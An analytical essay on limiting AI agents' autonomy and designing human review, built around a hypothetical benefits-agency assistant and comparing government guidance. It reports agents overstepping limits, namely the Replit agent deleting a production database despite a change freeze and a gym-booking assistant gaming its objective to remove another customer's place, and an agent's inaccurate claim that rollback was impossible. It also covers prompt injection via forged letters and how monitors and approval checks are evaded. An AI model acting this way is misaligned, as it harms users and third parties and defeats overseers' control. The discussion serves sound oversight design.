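Having a person involved does not by itself determine the level. In one of the paper's examples, people with little legal training describe a situation, and a model decides whether a particular law applies. The model only produces an answer, but Otten and colleagues put it at level 3 because its users cannot judge whether the answer is right. By the same reasoning, the assistant's drafts belong at level 1 only while caseworkers know the benefit rules well enough to correct them. Otten and colleagues say that the framework still needs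 validation, so its classes help organise a discussion but do not measure risk.

### Where the official texts draw the line

In its 2024 guidance, ANSSI bars AI systems from executing critical actions automatically, such as deploying firewall rules or network settings. It also requires human intervention, such as approval on a screen, for decisions with a major impact on the business or on the protection of people and assets. In the summary of its recommendations, ANSSI asks for human validation where an interaction is critical "to the organisation". This wording is risky for a benefits agency, because a misdirected payment that is trivial for the agency's budget may cause a claimant to lose her home.

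According to ANSSI's summary, the 2025 German-French paper calls for human supervision of critical decisions. Supervision is a looser term than validation, because a supervisor may watch a process without approving each step.

BSI's podcast episode *Agentic AI* presents a stricter view, which its guest, Benjamin Bechtloff of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives as his own and not BSI's. He recommends that a person at least press "accept" before an agent takes any action with real-world consequences, such as a transaction. When he develops agents for companies, he sorts their actions by how serious a mistake would be. An email to the wrong person is embarrassing, while an unwanted holiday booking may cost thousands of euros. He once gave an agent a disposable phone number and email address and asked it to find a removal company, and he discovered how far it had got when the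 company phoned him.

Singapore leaves more to the organisation. Its government launched a framework for agents in January 2026. According to the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should choose suitable uses, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define significant checkpoints that require human approval. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, lists the factors to consider when assessing the risk: how much error the field tolerates, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of actions, the level of autonomy and the complexity of the task. The framework sets no general limits on these factors, so two careful agencies could reach different conclusions about the same assistant. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026),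 an update on 20 May added case studies, some of which concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

The Five Eyes agencies put their limit on the task, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work.

| Text | What the limit applies to | What it requires | Consequence for changing an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, April 2024 | Critical actions and decisions | A person's validation | The assistant may prepare a change for a caseworker to approve |
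| BSI and ANSSI, August 2025 | Critical decisions | Human supervision | A person must be involved, perhaps without approving every change |
| Singapore, January 2026 | Whatever the organisation's risk assessment identifies | Limits on autonomy, with approval at checkpoints | Probably a checkpoint, but the benefits agency decides |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Any task that is sensitive or not low-risk | No agent | The assistant should not do this work |

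The Five Eyes limit is the strictest, but it applies to software that plans and acts. ANSSI wrote mainly about chatbots and document search, which often handle sensitive files, and it had no reason to exclude them from sensitive work altogether. The difference in strictness therefore doesn't show that governments have steadily tightened their advice.

### A limit that its own text seems to exceed

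Much of the May 2026 guidance is hard to reconcile with a rule that agents should do only low-risk work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents already support mission-critical capabilities in defence and critical infrastructure. They recommend that several agents and a person all approve high-stakes actions. They also want a person to approve system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, none of which seems to belong in low-risk work.

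One way to reconcile the two is to separate the risk of a task from the risk of individual actions within it. An agent that tidies up old files has a low-risk task but may come across a critical record, and the approval step catches that exception. The agencies support this reading by asking for controls so that an agent approved for low-risk work "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities".

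Alternatively, the agencies may intend the limit to loosen over time. They recommend beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks and then giving agents more access and autonomy in phases. They also intend their preference for reversibility over efficiency to be temporary. But the recommendation that sets the limit uses the word "only" and gives no end date.

It is also unclear whether "low-risk" describes a task before or after an organisation adds its controls. Changing a claimant's bank account is risky if the assistant can do it unaided, but may be low-risk if the claimant has to log in and confirm the number. The guidance asks organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but gives no threshold. An organisation could therefore add some controls to almost any use of an agent, call the remaining risk low and claim to comply. The rule is much more useful if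 organisations apply it to the task without its controls and require a named manager to justify any exception.

### The argument in premises

The agencies do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but their main points fit together like this:

1. An attacker can manipulate a language model, and a model can also act against its user's intentions without an attacker.
2. The controls around the model leave some residual risk.
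3. Autonomy lets an error take effect and spread before a person can correct it.
4. In sensitive uses, the resulting harm is grave or irreversible.
5. Organisations should therefore limit autonomy in sensitive uses.

The evidence for the first half of premise 1 is strong, since even the best models of 2026 sometimes follow injected instructions. A small example illustrates the second half. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

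Nobody had attacked the assistant. The directorate calls its behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. A single incident, known from a press report, cannot establish how often agents do this, but it does show that an organisation may misjudge the risk if it looks only at the task it is approving. Booking a gym class is about as low-risk and non-sensitive as a task can be, yet a person who had never agreed to deal with an agent lost a place. The directorate advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect outside services or other users.

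Premise 2 is true but weak, because some risk also remains after an organisation fits door locks or trains its staff. The case for limiting autonomy depends on how much risk remains for a particular action. In the redesigned assistant, a manipulated model can at most choose the wrong category for an email. Most of the remaining risk comes from the claimant login, so requiring a person to approve the model's choice would barely reduce it.

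The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support premise 3 by pointing out that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that one component's error can pass to others that trust it. Whether people can correct an error in time depends on how soon an action takes effect as well as on the agent's autonomy. For example, the three-day wait before the first payment to a new account gives a caseworker or the claimant time to reverse an unsupervised change. Approval in advance is therefore only one way to make correction possible, and for some tasks a delay is less burdensome.

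Premise 4 concerns actions that are both grave and irreversible, but many actions are only one of these. Losing the place on the waiting list was irreversible, at least for the agent, but presumably trivial. A stolen benefit payment is grave but partly reversible, because the agency can pay the claimant again, though perhaps not before her landlord acts. Disclosing the address of someone who is hiding from a violent partner is both grave and irreversible. Searching the handbook is neither, even in a system that handles sensitive records. The premise applies to particular actions, so "sensitive use" is too broad a category for deciding what to limit.

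Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face defended a much stronger conclusion in their February 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argued that risks to people grow as users give up more control to a system. The five-step argument cannot establish their conclusion, because it concerns sensitive uses and leaves developers free to build autonomous agents for other uses. One would also have to show that organisations cannot reliably keep such agents to harmless uses. The gym assistant is some evidence for this, since it interfered with a stranger's booking while carrying out an ordinary errand. But the interference caused little harm, and better access control in the booking system might have prevented it.

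Even the modest conclusion needs the further premise that having a person decide produces better results overall. Without that premise, the fact that agents fail does not show that people should make the decisions instead.

### The case for letting agents act

People suffer when decisions take longer. Suppose the assistant handles 30 genuine account changes a day, and requiring approval delays each by one working day. Over 250 working days, 7,500 claimants would wait an extra day. If one in 100 of them missed a payment date as a result, 75 people would get their money late. Most people would probably accept that to prevent five thefts. But if one in ten missed a payment date, 750 people would be late with their rent or short of food, and the choice would be harder. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would also take five hours of staff time a day, which caseworkers could have spent on difficult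 cases. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread across thousands of people and never appear in an incident report.

People also make bad decisions. The forged bank letter or a confident caller could fool a tired caseworker. Staff mistype account numbers, apply last year's rules and treat similar claimants differently. A public body that measures its agent's errors but not its staff's cannot know which is safer. The comparison may also change quickly, because developers release new models every few months. If a model already makes fewer mistakes than the person who approves its work, that person may be adding errors.

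The argument about delay is much stronger in cyber defence, where requiring human approval can itself cause irreversible harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, 2026 advice for security managers, warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. If malicious software starts encrypting files at three in the morning, an agent could disconnect the infected laptop within seconds. An analyst who has to wake up, log in and approve the action might take 20 minutes, by which time the software may have reached the file server.

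Geyer and Schwab (2025), in *Autonome Cyberabwehr*, outline a method of this kind for connected factories. It combines a language model, retrieved documents and an assessment of the organisation's own risks with standard operating procedures, which are steps people wrote beforehand. The method is meant to respond in real time and still leave a record that an auditor can follow. The article describes the concept and its technical challenges, but is not evidence that such a system defends a factory better than its staff do.

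These objections are good, but the comparison of error rates leaves out repeated attacks. A forged letter that fools one caseworker may not fool the next, whereas one that fools the model may keep working until somebody notices. A model can therefore be more reliable than the staff in ordinary work and still be a better target for forgers.

Delegating work to agents can also erode staff skills over time. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that, under the framework, organisations should make sure staff keep their basic skills as agents take over entry-level tasks. If no caseworker has changed an account by hand for two years, the agency will have trouble switching the assistant off or judging whether its work is still correct.

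The objections defeat a blanket ban on autonomy wherever data is sensitive, but they are weakest against a limit on actions that are hard to reverse and that text from a stranger can trigger. A benefits agency rarely needs to change a claimant's bank details within seconds, so it gives up little by waiting for evidence that the claimant asked for the change.

### Australia's advice on cyber defence

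The Australian Signals Directorate tries to balance speed and control in its advice on cyber defence. It recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. A person should approve high-impact actions and remains accountable for the outcome.

During an attack, AI may run several response plans simultaneously and at machine speed, while people still oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI should propose a response for staff to review. After the attack, it may start automated recovery, but a person should approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as restoring a system or rolling back data.

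Preapproval is the most useful idea here. People still decide, but they do so in advance and for a class of actions. For example, a security manager might decide that software may disconnect any staff laptop that starts encrypting shared files, but may never disconnect the payment server. The manager can spend an hour on that decision instead of 20 seconds in an emergency, and the software can act during an attack without waiting for approval.

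The advice is less clear about the limits of preapproval. The directorate also wants a person to approve "state-changing" actions, which would include disconnecting a laptop. Taken literally, this rule would let AI do little more than read and recommend. The two rules are consistent only if approval in advance counts as approval. ANSSI's 2024 text would be harder to satisfy because it gives automatic firewall rules as an example of what to avoid, and blocking an attacker's address at the firewall is among the most obvious responses to automate.

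A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. Staff can reconnect a server in a minute, but if the agent disconnects the payment system's server on the day benefits are due, claimants go without money until someone does. An attacker who learns what triggers the disconnection could cause the outage deliberately. A preapproved action therefore needs a limit on the harm it can do before it is reversed, such as a maximum number of laptops the agent can disconnect per hour.

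In one of the directorate's scenarios, a security team gives a model "relatively broad permissions" to look for combinations of small weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. This is hard to reconcile with the May guidance never to give an agent broad access. The model has little autonomy, because it finds and reports weaknesses but leaves the repairs to people. But it also collects information about the organisation's weak points that would be valuable to anyone who could manipulate the model, so its low autonomy does not make its broad access safe.

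### Evidence that would justify more autonomy

The Five Eyes agencies recommend graduated autonomy, which means making an agent more independent in steps while people continue to oversee and understand it. Continuous evaluation should determine when to extend its role and when to withdraw access after failures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not say how much evidence each step requires. For the bank-details tool, the stages might be:

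1. Caseworkers change the accounts. The assistant records what it would have done, and staff compare the results.
2. The assistant prepares each change, and a caseworker approves it.
3. The assistant makes changes that the claimant has confirmed after logging in. The payment system waits three days before using the new account.
4. The assistant makes changes on the basis of an email alone.

A record of successful work supports a move to greater autonomy only if it is long enough. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one change in 10,000 goes wrong, the agency would need about 30,000 correct changes in a row. At 30 a day, that would take 1,000 working days, or four years. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take only 100 working days, but that rate would still allow seven or eight wrong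 changes among the 7,500 made each year.

The supplier will probably replace the model well before the four years are up. Results from the old version will then be only weak evidence about the new one, and the agency will have to decide how much of the old count to keep. The agency could shorten the wait by testing the assistant on several years of past cases, as long as staff know the right answer to each.

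A clean record is also weak evidence that the assistant can withstand attacks. Fraudsters may ignore an assistant that only drafts replies, then target it once it can change accounts. The agency needs testers who know how the assistant works, try to redirect payments and can adapt their attempts. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test tools in their own environment, including with incomplete information and malicious activity, and to ask suppliers for figures from operational use instead of marketing claims.

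The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during such tests, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They recommend testing an agent at different levels of autonomy, because one that performs well when a person approves each step may not do so unsupervised. In the second stage, for example, caseworkers may quietly correct errors that nobody would catch in the third.

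For comparison, the agency would also need figures on how often caseworkers change the wrong account, how long claimants wait and how many miss a payment as a result. If the assistant, under realistic attack, made fewer serious errors than staff, and the agency could detect and reverse those errors, the old limit would be hard to defend. The agency should decide beforehand what would return the assistant to the previous stage, because managers who have already reassigned the caseworkers will be tempted to dismiss an unexplained change as a one-off.

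For the bank-details tool, the third stage relies mainly on the claimant's confirmation. A web form could make the same change without a model, so the agency would gain little by using an agent. The fourth stage would require proof of who sent each email, and accuracy tests cannot provide it.

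## Human review and the conditions under which it works

Limiting an agent's autonomy helps only if the person who takes over the decision makes it well. Human review means a person examines a proposed or completed action and has the power to refuse, correct or reverse it. A caseworker who has that power but cannot tell a genuine request from a forged one slows the process without making it safer.

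### Before, during and after an action

A person can approve an action in advance, supervise it while it happens, review it afterwards or hear an appeal from someone it affected. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend control points of the first three kinds. They leave out appeals, perhaps because they are writing about an organisation's security rather than fairness to the people it serves.

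| Form of review | Example for the casework assistant | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | A caseworker allows or refuses a change of account | Actions that are grave and hard to reverse | Honest claimants wait too |
| Supervision during | A caseworker watches the assistant clear a backlog and can pause it | Long jobs made up of small, mostly reversible steps | A single tool call finishes before anyone can react |
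| Review after | Staff check yesterday's account changes | Actions that staff can still reverse | It comes too late once the money has gone |
| Appeal | A claimant reports a missing payment | Any action that affects a person, as a backstop | She has to notice the problem and know whom to tell |

An organisation can often change which form of review an action needs. With the three-day wait before the first payment to a new account, review afterwards protects the money as well as prior approval would. Nobody can take back a disclosed address, so the agency needs to approve disclosures beforehand or use an assistant that cannot disclose addresses.

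Appeals come last, but they draw on the best information. The claimant knows whether she has changed banks, and nobody at the agency does.

### The Five Eyes rules

The May 2026 guidance has three main rules on approval. System designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval. Organisations classify the agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match. The agent carries out a high-impact action only after a person approves it.

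The first rule matters most when an attacker has misled the model. If the casework assistant could decide which changes were unusual enough to show a caseworker, an attacker could avoid review by describing the request in the forged bank letter as routine. Ordinary code should therefore set the threshold, for example in a payment system that holds every change of account until a caseworker approves it.

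Likelihood is hard to use as a criterion for the second rule. The agency can estimate how often staff mistype an account number because the rate is fairly stable, but the absence of past attacks is weak evidence about future ones. Impact and reversibility should therefore count for more when a stranger's text can trigger an action.

### The Replit deletion

An incident from July 2025, ten months before the guidance, is a useful test of these rules. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from a user's description. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes and explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

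Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) presents them as his claims. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence, as is any model's account of its own actions.

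Lemkin, the operator, had followed the first rule on paper by deciding that changes needed his approval. But his decision existed only as an instruction to the model, so whether he got to approve anything depended on the agent's behaviour. The rule needs to add that whoever sets the threshold must also enforce it outside the model. The guidance makes this point only elsewhere, in its advice on constraints that agents cannot override.

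The second rule is difficult to apply because an agent may misjudge whether an action is reversible. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he later recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature covering database changes. An organisation should therefore classify actions as reversible or irreversible by reading the documentation and practising a recovery, never by asking the agent.

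Under the third rule, Lemkin would have seen a request to delete the production database during a freeze. He would probably have refused it, although someone who had approved a hundred harmless commands that day might not have read it closely.

Replit's remedies relied only partly on approval. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases is the strongest of the three remedies because it limits what the agent can reach even if nobody notices a dangerous request. Review after the event also worked in this case, once Lemkin stopped relying on the agent's answer and tried the recovery himself.

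### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context.

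The article does not require approval of every action. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, and even there it allows exceptions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses a high-risk system must itself assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

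The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The date for systems inside products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028. A timeline by the privacy think tank FPF (2026) also lists a separate August 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. An agency that bought its assistant early should check which date applies to it.

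It should also find out whether the assistant is high-risk. The category includes systems in critical areas of public administration, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper. A system that helps decide who receives benefits would be more likely to qualify than one that answers questions about payment dates.

The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. As issued, it calls for human oversight suited to the use, training for operators and a way for affected people to appeal. The UK government's AI Playbook, published for civil servants in February 2025, is guidance rather than law. Its ten principles include meaningful human control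 at the right stages. Either government can revise its document without new legislation, so a public body should confirm the current version before relying on it.

None of these texts specifies how many bad decisions a reviewer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance* describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Only an experiment could establish whether an overseer stops fraudulent payments, because a checklist could confirm only that the agency had appointed her, trained her and given her a stop button.

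### What 1,053 reviewers missed

ANSSI demands human validation on the grounds that people have a "capacity for discernment". The largest recent measurement of that capacity comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

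A high approval rate can occur even when review is working. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention or approving out of habit, a researcher has to include requests known to be dangerous and count how many they refuse.

Anthropic studied this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a specially built environment, where the software replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

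The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate model that checked the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

A second check by a person adds little when that person sees only the command that the software has just passed. The checking model let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of these. If Anthropic had required approval from both, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

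The testers may have done worse than careful staff would, because the code was not theirs and their mistakes could not harm anyone. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was about to make automatic checking the default. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which people in ordinary jobs can forget. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the forged bank letter would be harder to recognise.

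Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking. These figures are much weaker evidence. They cover only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, so they are not rates for ordinary use, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

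Users also respond to frequent approval requests by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Requiring approval for everything may therefore lead to less review than requiring it rarely.

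### Green's critique of oversight rules

Public officials face a similar problem with older kinds of software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents on two controversial American risk-assessment tools. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Others require a person to make the final decision or call for "meaningful" review.

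Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the oversight the policies call for. The second flaw follows from the first. If the presence of a reviewer makes an algorithm acceptable, governments can adopt faulty tools without fixing them, and the public gets a false sense of security.

Green's evidence mostly concerns software that makes predictions about people, for example to help a judge decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The reviewer has to assess a forecast that nobody can verify at the time. A caseworker reviewing a change of account has an easier task, because someone can ask the claimant whether the new account is hers. His finding therefore applies fully to an assistant that estimates whether a claimant is honest, but less strongly to one that proposes a fact a person can check.

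Workload is part of the explanation in both settings. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

### Signs of review that works

There is weaker evidence that human review works. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are evidently reading the plans. A plan appears once per task, describes the work in ordinary language and concerns what the user wanted, which the user knows well. However, Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were dangerous, and many users may have preferred a different approach. The figure is therefore evidence that users pay attention to plans, but not that they can accurately identify dangerous ones.

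One suggestion is to ask people about goals and leave individual commands to software. Anthropic's automatic mode partly works this way. A separate model judges each risky action against written criteria, and when an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checking model missed 17%.

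This arrangement may or may not meet the first Five Eyes rule. Anthropic and its customers write the criteria, so people decide in general what needs approval. But a model applies the criteria to each action, and its mistakes can keep actions that need approval from reaching a person. A strict reader would say this delegates the decision to the AI system. The benefits agency can avoid the question for its most dangerous tool by using code to send every change of account to a person, so that no model decides which ones need approval.

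### Every step, or only the bank details

Suppose a caseworker oversees 100 emails a day and the assistant makes four tool calls for each. If she has to approve every call, she receives 400 requests, which take 3 hours 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. She would reach her fiftieth request after 25 minutes and have 350 left. Twenty caseworkers would each have to do this every day to cover the agency's full 2,000 emails.

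A reviewer can read a request in thirty seconds but cannot verify it in that time. The screen would show the claimant's name, the new account number and perhaps the letter that supplied the number. These details would match even if the letter were forged.

The agency could instead require approval only for the 30 or so account changes a day and spend ten minutes on each. The table leaves out the time caseworkers spend reading drafts before sending them, which is the same in both cases.

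| | Approve every tool call | Approve only account changes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 8,000 | 30 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Total staff time a day | 66 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| What the caseworker checks | The assistant's request | The claimant's own confirmation |

The second arrangement gives each important request 20 times as much attention and takes less than a tenth of the total time. During the ten minutes, the caseworker rings the claimant on a number that was on file before the email arrived, and checks that nobody has changed it recently. She asks the claimant to state the new account number rather than reading it out for confirmation. If nobody answers, the old account stays in place and the agency writes to the claimant's recorded address.

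Claimants who can log in could confirm the change online, so only those who cannot would need a call. If 20 of the 30 confirmed online, the remaining calls would take 1 hour 40 minutes a day.

This saving depends on other controls. Nobody would approve the assistant's look-ups, so permissions would have to limit which records it can open. A caseworker would still need to notice if a draft contained another claimant's details.

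### Conditions for useful review

The more requests staff must review, the less time they have for each. With five staff hours a day for review, an agency can make 30 ten-minute checks or 600 thirty-second ones. It should work out how long a careful check takes before deciding how many actions need one. If the checks would take more time than staff have, the agency should remove some of the assistant's tools rather than shorten the checks.

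The reviewer must be competent to judge what she is reviewing. A caseworker can check an account number with a claimant, but she could not tell whether a database command was safe, as a reviewer of Lemkin's agent would have needed to.

Independent information matters most against an attacker, and it has to come by a route that whoever wrote the email could not influence. The assistant's explanation is not independent, since it may repeat claims from the forged letter. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the model that checks actions, so that neither the agent nor a hostile document can lead that model to a bad decision. Similarly, the agency could hide the assistant's reasons until the caseworker has spoken to the claimant.

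Reviewers must have the authority to refuse in practice as well as in their job descriptions. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a form and a conversation with a supervisor, the agency is signalling to staff that it wants approvals. A target for approvals per hour has the same effect. The software must also carry out only what the reviewer approved. An approval should cover one claimant and one account number, and the payment system should reject any change that differs from what the caseworker saw.

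The agency can test whether these conditions hold by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. Once a week, it could put an invented fraudulent change into the queue, with safeguards so that no real account changes, and count how often caseworkers stop it. If they stopped all 50 in a year, the true miss rate would be below about 6%, with 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to frauds like the invented ones. Staff who learn that tests are common may also become more alert, which the agency would probably welcome.

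### Do reviewers merely absorb the blame?

As part of the second flaw he identifies, Green argues that oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto "lower-level human operators". Suppose a caseworker with 400 requests a day approves the forged change. The log records her name and the time, but not the manager who chose the assistant, gave it the bank-details tool and allowed 30 seconds per request. An inquiry can then conclude that a member of staff made an error.

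The charge is justified against that arrangement, because the caseworker's approval gave the claimant almost no protection and gave the agency someone to blame. The charge is much weaker when the review requires a call to the claimant by the caseworker, who then contributes evidence that the system lacked. If she skips the call and approves the change anyway, it is fair to hold her responsible.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but a clear assignment can still be unfair if it simply blames whoever approved the action. A better rule would make each party responsible for what it controls. Caseworkers would be responsible for carrying out the check, and managers for whether the check works, including the workload and the results of the weekly tests. The supplier would be responsible for showing the reviewer exactly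 what the software is about to do.

Green goes further and proposes institutional oversight in place of blanket rules about reviewers. An agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. Green would forbid an unsuitable system even if a person reviewed its output, though he does not want governments to abandon human judgement.

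This rightly puts the burden on the people who choose the system, but it has drawbacks. Public approval takes time, and the agency would have to decide whether a new model from the supplier requires a new justification. Publishing details of which changes staff check would also help fraudsters. The agency could instead publish how often its reviewers catch test frauds, keep the exact procedure confidential, and have an outside auditor confirm the published figure.
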